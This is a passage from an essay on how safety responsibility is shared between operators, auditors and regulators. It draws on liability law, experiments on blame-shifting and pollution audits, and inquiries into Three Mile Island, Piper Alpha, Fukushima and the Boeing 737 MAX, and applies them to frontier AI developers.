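Nuclear plants need licences and face close official inspection, yet their operators keep the main responsibility for safety. The first principle in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) gives "prime responsibility for safety" to the person or organisation responsible for the facility or activity that creates the radiation risk. The accompanying text adds that a licence holder cannot delegate it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, requires member countries to ensure that licence holders bear this responsibility.

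The agency's second principle calls for an independent regulator, so the agency does not expect operators to manage safety alone. The regulator and the operator must each do their jobs, and an operator that has passed an inspection must still act if it later finds a cracked pipe.

An operator can be responsible for preventing an accident without being liable for all its costs. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of large reactors to buy private insurance and, since amendments in 1975, to contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims whose claims were still unpaid.

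The cap reduces operators' financial incentive to prevent the very worst accidents, but it doesn't entitle them to be less careful. Kierans and colleagues report that operators also stay liable for harm that third parties cause if the plant's security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise be responsible for harm that other people do with their models. Under that rule, a developer whose frontier model was stolen would share responsibility for the harm the thieves did with it.

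### Negligence claims over AI

AI developers have no special exemption from negligence law in the United States. In 2024, Choi noted that a California bill, SB 1047, would write a duty of reasonable care into statute, but that courts could impose such a duty without one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a few days later.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product liability claims to proceed. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle, so the case did not establish how much care a chatbot company must take.

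Courts may also reject attempts to blame the AI itself. In a Canadian case described in *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that the case was unusually easy, with one identifiable victim, a simple chain of causes and a tribunal able to hear it.

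A frontier developer would have better defences than Air Canada. It could argue that a criminal's misuse was unforeseeable, or that another company had retrained the model and changed its behaviour. Choi thinks courts might accept the retraining argument more readily, since they have sometimes held that firms should foresee malicious users. Developers might also try to avoid liability by contracting out data work, which would test whether courts extend non-delegable duties to AI.

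It may also be hard to identify one company that should have known about the danger, because the developer and the companies that use its model each have only some of the relevant information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the main regulatory responsibility on the company that uses the AI for a regulated activity, while giving other firms duties based on what each knew and could control.

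### European liability law and American safe harbours

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have allowed judges to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, and has since withdrawn it. Victims must therefore bring negligence claims under each country's own rules.

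The EU is still going ahead with the revised Product Liability Directive it adopted in 2024. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or personal data caused by a defective product, without proving that the manufacturer was negligent.

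If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, courts must presume it was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Obeying the rules is a complete defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. Manufacturers can generally also escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may limit this defence. This last defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, whose faults are often new to science.

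Some American legislators have proposed the opposite, *safe harbours* that protect developers from certain lawsuits if they meet conditions. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their models if the developers publish technical information about those models.

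A safe harbour might persuade developers to accept outside checks that no law requires. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier, as they might with Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. If a certificate only creates a presumption that the developer took care, a victim could rebut it with emails showing that staff knew of a danger the certifier had missed. Full immunity would make those emails irrelevant, and the developer would have less reason to tell the certifier about them.

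### Where liability and moral duty come apart

The court in Jerry Saiz's case had to apply rules that had little to do with who was at fault. The jury put 60% of the fault on the electrical contractor, 25% on the architect and 15% on the school district. But New Mexico barred claims against builders ten years after a project's completion, so the family could not sue the contractor or the architect, even though the delay made the contractor's mistake no less serious. The district was immune from the wider liability that Ransom had recognised, and owed about $170,000 of the $1.25 million in damages.

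An employer with a non-delegable duty may have to pay for a contractor's mistake even when the employer is not to blame, having done everything that anyone could reasonably expect. Negligence law also requires an injury, so a developer that releases a model it knows to be dangerous may deserve blame but owes no damages if nothing goes wrong. Choi compares this with a driver who runs a red light without hitting anybody.

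For these reasons, a court's decision about who pays is weak evidence about who had a moral duty, but the judges' reasoning may be more useful. Stevens observed that manufacturers often see new dangers before the regulator does, which would still be true if Congress had barred Levine's lawsuit. If Medtronic had discovered that its catheters were bursting in normal use, surgeons would have needed a warning whether or not their patients could sue.

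## Experiments on shifted blame, inspections and auditors

Companies often worry about public blame as well as legal damages, and customers and voters assign blame without waiting for a verdict. Economists have used laboratory games to test whether people blame someone less for a harmful decision if another person makes it, and field trials to test whether outside auditors and inspectors make firms more careful.

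### Whether blame follows the decision

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split, with five points for everyone, or an unfair one, with nine each for A and B and one each for the other two. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the two remaining players could give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others. The researchers treated these deductions as a measure of blame.

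This version had 144 participants. Half of them could punish, and they said in advance what they would do in each situation. When A chose the unfair split, A lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When A delegated and B chose it, A lost 1.31 points and B lost 3.96.

The threat of punishment was also a strong reason to delegate. Only 17% of the A players delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. After deductions, an A player who delegated could expect more points (5.93) than one who chose the fair split (4.80) or the unfair one (4.73).

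To test whether people would see through this trick with practice, the researchers had another 96 students play ten rounds. The pattern of punishment did not change, and punishers still spared the A players who delegated. The share of A players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, apparently because they had learned that delegating worked in their favor.

In one version, A could leave the choice to a die with a 40% chance of an unfair result. When the result was unfair, A lost 2.98 points, which was less than the 4.64 points A lost for choosing the unfair split directly but much more than after delegating to a person. In another version, A could get the unfair split only by delegating. A's loss was then 1.53 points, not significantly different from the 1.31 in the original version.

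Bartling and Fischbacher explain most of this with a measure of how much each player's move raised the chance of the unfair result. Most participants in a separate session believed that A and B players would choose similarly. Handing the choice to B therefore hardly changed the chance of an unfair result, whereas B made that result certain by choosing it. The measure assigns 2% of the responsibility to A and 98% to B, and it predicted punishment better than measures based only on outcomes or intentions. By the same reasoning, a firm that moved a decision from a strict inspector to a lenient one would keep much of the responsibility, because the move would have made the harm more likely.

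Bartling and Fischbacher describe a 2011 experiment by Lucas Coffman in which a player could either keep $10 that would otherwise have gone to a recipient, or take the money from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share. Observers punished the player less for taking the money from the intermediary, although the intermediary had no choice and the recipient got nothing either way.

Some businesses sell this protection openly. The McShane Group, a consultancy that supplied temporary executives to troubled companies, advertised that these executives could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". An AI developer could likewise hire a testing company and point to its approval after an accident. If the public then mainly blamed the testers, the developer would have less reason to choose strict ones.

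The game resembles hiring a tester more than it resembles public regulation. B gained exactly as much from the unfair split as A did, whereas an honest regulator gains nothing from a dangerous release. The deductions also measure whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame. American and English courts that impose non-delegable duties are much harder on the person who delegates than these students were.

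### Agents who need to be hired again

Delegation may also change the decision itself. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals could keep hiring agents who gave little away, without having to tell them to do so.

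Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders. The same could happen with a developer's managers and its outside testers, if the managers thought the testers had approved the model and the testers thought they had only answered the questions in their contract.

Delegation does not always make decisions more selfish. In Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, principals chose whether to divide the money themselves or leave it to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave recipients less than the agents did. Perhaps the principals who most wanted the money kept the decision because they did not trust anyone else to divide it.

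The two results may be compatible if the agents' incentives differed. In the earlier experiments, agents earned money by being hired, so they had reason to please the principal. An agent with no such reason is free to be generous to a stranger. If so, the terms on which a developer hires outside safety testers would matter more than the fact that they are outsiders.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

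A rival's likely behaviour rarely removes a developer's moral duty, but people may still use it as an excuse. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper by Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, reports experiments in which somebody else might take a selfish action if a participant turned it down. This possibility made participants more likely to act selfishly only when there was no social norm that the action was immoral.

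The published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. If this is right, a developer would find the excuse most tempting when a danger is new, because engineers have had no time to form a norm about it.

Other experiments give mixed results. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, cite an experimental market in which participants agreed with a norm against using the excuse but then ignored it, and their moral restraint disappeared entirely. The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 2,414 people in Germany, who made three choices between a cheap product and a more expensive one that caused less carbon dioxide. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train ride that would emit 156 kg less. To make the choices matter, the researchers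 carried out one choice for a fifth of the participants, who either received the price difference in money or had a charity cut emissions by the amount saved.

Some participants also read that someone else might take the flight if they did not, and others read that their seat might go to waste. In preliminary results, both excuses made people choose the polluting option more often. The excuse about waste had the larger effect and worked for flights, apples and shirts. Both excuses also led people to expect more selfishness from others and to see it as more acceptable.

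The excuse about waste may appeal to an AI developer that has just spent heavily on training a model. Not releasing the model can feel wasteful even to managers who are confident that no rival will build one like it. Releasing it for that reason would be a mistake, because the money is gone either way and does not justify taking a new risk. Danzer and Holzmann point out a similar weakness in both excuses for flying, because airlines eventually run fewer flights if enough people choose not to fly.

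People who fear that others will replace them do not necessarily favour a rule that binds everybody. Holzmann (2026) had participants vote on a carbon price. Making consumers replaceable lowered support by five percentage points when the revenue went into the general state budget, but did not lower it when the money was used in either of two other ways. A developer that says it has to race because its rivals do might therefore not support a rule to slow them all down.

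Market competition may get too much of the blame for moral lapses. In a 2013 experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech let participants accept money in return for the death of a laboratory mouse. About 46% accepted €10 when they decided alone, but many more agreed to such a deal when they traded with others in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated this difference, but noted that market traders had several chances to make a deal, while people deciding alone had only one. Their additional experiments indicate that this repetition, rather than the market, eroded moral values. A developer that decides every few months whether to release another model might become less scrupulous in the same way, even if it had no rivals.

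### Rules that replace goodwill

Friedman's arrangement leaves firms to obey the law and pursue profit, so it matters whether a new law makes people care less about what it does not require. The best-known warning is the childcare study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which a fine for late collection led to a lasting rise in lateness. They followed ten centres for 20 weeks. Six fined late parents 10 shekels, about $3, from the fifth week to the sixteenth, and the other four charged nothing. Late arrivals at the six roughly doubled.

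The study covered few centres and one very small fine, which cost parents less than a babysitter would have. The fine's lasting effect is still a reason to be careful about repealing a weak safety rule in the hope that the old sense of duty will return.

Danz, Engelmann and Kübler (2020) studied a different kind of rule, a minimum wage, in *Do Legal Standards Affect Ethical Concerns of Consumers?* Their 640 participants played in groups of five, each with one consumer, two firms and one worker per firm. In each round the firms set a price and a wage, and the consumer bought up to ten units worth 25 points each. Workers made no decisions and earned only the wage their firm paid per unit. If both firms charged 20 and paid 10, and the consumer bought five units from each, all five players earned 50 points.

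Half of the groups played 20 rounds without a minimum wage and then 20 with one, and the other half played in the opposite order. The minimum was 3 points in some groups and 6 in others, both well below the 10 points of an equal split. Purely selfish players would have kept wages at the legal minimum, or at zero when there was none. But most consumers sometimes bought from the more expensive firm, either to reward it for paying a higher wage or to make sure that both workers earned something.

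Consumers became less willing to pay for fairness when a minimum wage was introduced, and more willing when it was removed. These shifts were larger than changes in prices and wages could explain. Introducing the minimum still raised workers' pay, and removing it lowered their pay, because the direct effect of the rule outweighed consumers' reduced concern for fairness. Average wages stayed between 12% and 64% above the minimum, depending on the version of the experiment, so some restraint beyond what the law required remained.

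The childcare fine and the minimum wage differ in two ways that may explain the opposite results. Parents could pay the fine and keep arriving late, whereas the software prevented firms from paying less than the minimum. The centres also imposed the fine on their own customers, who might have taken it as a sign of distrust, while the wage rule came from outside the market. AI legislation is closer to the wage rule in that it also comes from outside the market. Whether it constrains developers as the software constrained firms depends on enforcement, because a developer that can ignore a safety standard for a small penalty is in much the same position as the parents.

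A standard could also weaken pressure from a developer's customers. After Parliament set a minimum, a hospital that used to pay extra for a carefully tested model might assume that all legal models are safe enough and buy the cheapest one. If the minimum left out an important danger, the hospital would no longer be paying anyone to look for it. Danz, Engelmann and Kübler say in *How minimum wages and consumer preferences for fair treatment of workers interact* that the total effect of a regulation depends on the specifics of the market.

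### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required many industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution each year. Until 2009 the plants chose and paid the auditors, much as Hamman's principals hired their agents. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013).

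The trial lasted two years and included 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards to check their accuracy. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was actually over the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from picking better auditors.

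The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, since the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity.

The trial is unusually strong evidence for two of the conditions of delegation: information and independence. The old audits produced a lot of paperwork but taught the regulator very little, because the auditors depended on the plants for their next job. But the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the central fund, the repeated measurements or the bonuses. A government that copied only the central fund might get less honest audits than the Gujarat trial did.

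The trial suggests a change to Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private AI regulators. The government could assign a regulator to each developer instead of letting developers choose. This would lose some of the competition that was meant to make the regulators inventive.

### When more inspections help

A regulator can also send its own inspectors. In "The Value of Regulatory Discretion" (2018), the same four economists reported a trial with 960 industrial plants in Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for half of the plants, chosen at random. Those plants complied with pollution standards only slightly more often than the rest.

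The likely reason is that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest as many as ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters, the plants that officials were most willing to punish. Using a mathematical model, the researchers estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose would cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

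Local knowledge therefore made enforcement far more effective. In Gujarat, most visits would have been wasted if officials had not been allowed to choose which sites to inspect, though a legislator who fears corruption might want to remove that discretion, and in some countries that could be wise. A regulator of frontier AI could easily decide which companies to visit, because there are only a few. It would have more trouble deciding what to inspect inside each one, and random checks of a developer's thousands of tests might miss the one that mattered.

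Random inspections worked better in California, where the state's workplace safety agency already chose some employers in dangerous industries at random. In a 2012 article in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this as a natural experiment, comparing 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not picked. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put employers out of business.

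The injury figures came from insurance claims, which could have fallen merely because inspected employers discouraged workers from claiming. That would probably have hidden minor injuries more than serious ones, but the researchers found reductions in both. The study covered mostly smaller businesses with a single site, and such employers may learn things from an inspection that a large company's safety department already knows.

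The California and Gujarat results are compatible because the two experiments tested different things. In California, researchers compared workplaces that got a random inspection with workplaces that did not. In Gujarat, they compared many visits with fewer, and the worst polluters were already getting plenty. One visit to a workplace that is rarely inspected may do more good than a fifth visit to a factory that officials already visit often.

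The three field trials also help explain what makes enforcement work. Better audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator had the power to act on them. The extra visits achieved little because most turned up nothing that officials would punish. A regulator that doubled its staff without improving its information could achieve just as little. One with excellent information but no power to stop a release would presumably do no better, although none of these trials tested that.

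### Harms too rare for a trial

Smoke and workplace injuries are well suited to field trials. An engineer can repeat an auditor's chimney reading a week later and get a comparable result, and hundreds of workplaces have enough injuries in a few years to detect a 9.4% difference. AI auditors looking for an unprecedented danger have no comparable instrument and few past cases to check their judgement against.

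Suppose that frontier developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and that inspections would halve it. A researcher assigns five developers to an inspected group and five to an uninspected one, and waits ten years. The uninspected group has a 61% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the inspected group 78%. Nearly half the time, neither group has one, and the trial seems to show that inspections make no difference. If one developer in the uninspected group does cause a catastrophe, that could easily be bad luck, and the result would come too late to prevent it.

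A different weakness of the laboratory games is their small stakes. An A player in Zurich who chose the unfair split gained about $10 more than from the fair one, and nobody risked serious harm. People might be less willing to delegate a choice if lives depended on it, or they might be even more eager to. They might also punish a chief executive who used a testing company to avoid blame far more harshly than students punished player A.

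Researchers can still test parts of the regulatory system that would have to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator could put known faults into several models, give the models to different auditors, and compare how many faults they report when the developer pays them and when a central fund does. Repeating this every year would show whether the auditors could find the kinds of fault the regulator already knew how to make, and whether they reported them honestly.

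## Accident inquiries and industry records from nuclear power, offshore oil, chemicals and aviation

Catastrophes are too rare to study in field trials, but some industries have had one, followed by a long inquiry into who should have prevented it. Investigators could question witnesses and read company records, so their reports describe in detail how firms and regulators divided the safety work.

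### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as designed to release pressure but then stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed that the valve had closed and that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though little radiation reached the public.

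Metropolitan Edison, the utility, ran the Three Mile Island plant and trained its operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the plant and set the training standards. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the accident. It found that the operators' training had met the NRC's standards but that the standards were "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*.

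The NRC's reviews concentrated on parts labelled "safety-related". The relief valve was not labelled because the block valve behind it could stop a leak, and the block valve was not labelled because it had the relief valve in front of it. The utility had initially decided which parts to label, subject to the NRC's approval. In the *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), Kemeny and his colleagues concluded that the labels had led the industry merely to comply with the NRC's rules and to "equate that compliance with operational safety".

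An AI developer could make the same mistake. It might not test whether its model refuses to help with weapons because it expects a separate filter to catch the answer, and it might not test the filter because it expects the model to refuse.

The industry had also missed a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated, but by the time of the accident in Pennsylvania, neither had told other plants what their operators should do.

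Time reported that the NRC proposed to fine Metropolitan Edison $155,000, the most the law allowed. A larger fine would probably not have prevented the accident, since the company already had far more to lose. It lost a new reactor, and the clean-up alone cost about $1 billion. The more important failure was that the people who understood the danger had not told those running the plant about it.

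### Inspectors from other power plants

Kemeny's commission wanted a reformed NRC, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each American plant about every two years, watch people at work and grade the plant. The grade is confidential, but the heads of the other utilities hear it.

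The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the utilities put up with this because they believed another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Each utility therefore had a stake in how well the others ran their plants.

INPO also had outside help. The mutual company that insures the plants' property requires them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. The NRC can shut a plant. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

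American reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980, and typically fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. This improvement can't be credited entirely to the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules over the same period. In 2002, however, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. INPO's teams had missed the damage, and the NRC had let the owner delay by several weeks the inspection that revealed it.

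### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry set up its own scheme in 1989, with much less power. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and surveys found that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association required its members, about 180 companies, to adopt a programme called Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all.

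The codes listed areas for a company to work on without specifying the results it should achieve. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was partly responsible for this leniency, since it often limits how far rivals may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

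Supporters of self-regulation schemes thought they could work without penalties because the heads of lagging companies would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, new norms would spread, and engineers would exchange useful methods. Sceptics expected dirty companies to join to look clean. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. Cunningham (1994) identified similar problems with the programme in *Policing Pollution*, a study for an Australian research council.

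King and Lenox tested the two views by comparing members' and non-members' toxic emissions in federal records, adjusting for plant size and industry. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Without the comparison, the programme might have looked like a success, because the whole industry's emissions were falling. Lenox attributed the industry-wide decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

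Companies had chosen whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that were not recorded. Non-members could also have copied the programme's ideas. But the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and also found that it did not reduce pollution, though it did reduce accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, a voluntary programme without penalties for AI developers might prevent faults that embarrass its members but do little to prevent harm to outsiders.

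The trade association responded to the criticism by saying that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King has since argued that successful schemes need an impartial check on whether members comply, and either pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. INPO had both the impartial check and the outside pressure from early on.

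### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the platform restarted a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from the pipework, as a member of Parliament explained in a debate (Hansard, 1990). Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. Two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump after the first explosion.

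Occidental's written permit system on Piper Alpha should have told the night shift about the missing valve. The Department of Energy inspected the platform but also wanted Britain to produce more oil. A professor writing in The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* (1993) thought the oil companies had run the industry "virtually on their own terms". An inspector had visited the platform the month before the accident and noticed nothing seriously wrong with the permits. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, described the department's inspections in his 1990 report as "superficial to the point of being of little use".

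Cullen's main proposal was the *safety case*, in which an operator must argue, with evidence, that its installation is safe enough to run. He thought detailed rules encouraged companies to look no further than the rules. Britain had required something similar to a safety case from its most hazardous chemical plants on land since 1984. Cullen also wanted a stronger regulator, and recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), as Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990) reported. The government and the industry accepted all 106 of his recommendations, according to FABIG, an engineering group concerned with fires and explosions.

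A safety case for an offshore platform starts with a list of the ways a major accident could happen, such as a gas leak near a pump. The operator estimates how likely each one is and how much harm it would cause. It must also show that the crew could shelter from a fire long enough to escape, that managers would notice if the permit system stopped working, and that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In British law, this last test means the operator must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A precaution that costs £3 million and prevents £2 million of expected harm may therefore still be compulsory.

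HSE's engineers question the argument in the operator's safety case, and the operator may not run the platform until they accept it. They also visit to check whether the platform matches its description. Under an ordinary rulebook, a company may carry on when nobody knows whether a hazard is under control, as long as no rule covers that hazard. Under the safety case, this uncertainty counts against the operator. This helps with coverage, the first condition of delegation, because the operator, rather than the regulator, has to think of every hazard in advance. Some AI developers have borrowed the idea of a safety case.

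The method also has weaknesses. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* calls the new regulations a major step in the right direction but finds gaps in them. After Cullen's report, the head of the Institution of Chemical Engineers said that nobody should treat the permit system as a "charm" or an excuse for not monitoring the workplace, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* (1990). The same goes for a safety case, because an operator may write an impressive document and then stop thinking about the risks.

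In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with another company acting as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must already be safe. A regulator therefore needs staff who can recognise a weak safety argument and are willing to reject it.

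### Fukushima

Japan had safety rules and a licensing system when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. The water knocked out the power for the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The operator was Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

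A commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. This is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, yet the regulator did not make the company act. Earlier, another government safety body had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and had asked the operators to supply the reasons why they need not.

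TEPCO cannot easily defend itself by saying that it followed the rules, because the industry had helped keep them weak. In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers also calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the Fukushima Daiichi plant, far higher than its defences could stop. Managers asked for further study instead of building a wall.

Another utility did better under the same regulator. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's centre and was hit by a tsunami about 13 metres high, but all three of its reactors shut down safely. Decades earlier, the company had chosen a site almost 15 metres above the sea, although it first expected tsunamis of only about three metres. Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer who advised the company, knew of much larger tsunamis in the region's past and had insisted on the extra height. The two plants differed in many other ways, including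 luck, but a company's own precautions evidently still mattered when the regulator required too little.

In 2012, Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the economy ministry. The authority wrote stricter standards that existing reactors had to meet before restarting.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An American manufacturer may not sell a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The agency cannot check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has let some of the manufacturers' employees check designs. They work for the company but are supposed to represent the FAA. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the agency meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and check new and safety-critical ones itself.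 In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing corrected for this with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019 much the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

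Boeing's staff had seen signs of the danger. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. Another of these representatives asked in 2015 whether one failed sensor could set off MCAS.

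Boeing also had reasons to avoid drawing attention to the software. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016 Boeing's managers made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

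Some of this was lawful, since no rule required Boeing to give the FAA the test pilot's result. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. "It was compliant and not safe, and people died," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters, according to Good Morning America. Kemeny had made almost the same complaint about nuclear power 41 years earlier.

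The House committee found problems with the other conditions of delegation too:

- *Independence.* In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who replied had felt "undue pressure". FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own experts, for instance over protection from lightning on another aircraft, the 787.
- *Enforcement.* In 2015 Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement cases and investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits over the years in question exceeded $80 billion.
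- *Timely correction.* After the first crash the FAA reminded pilots how to deal with such a failure but let the MAX keep flying. Its own analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

The Democrats, DeFazio's party, had a majority on the committee, and the majority's staff wrote the report. They investigated only Boeing's delegation programme. A separate panel appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall.

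Congress nevertheless changed the law that December. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, the agency approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and company managers face penalties for interfering with them. Problems in Boeing's factories continued after the law passed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it, and the FAA then capped Boeing's monthly MAX production.

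### Aviation's long safety record

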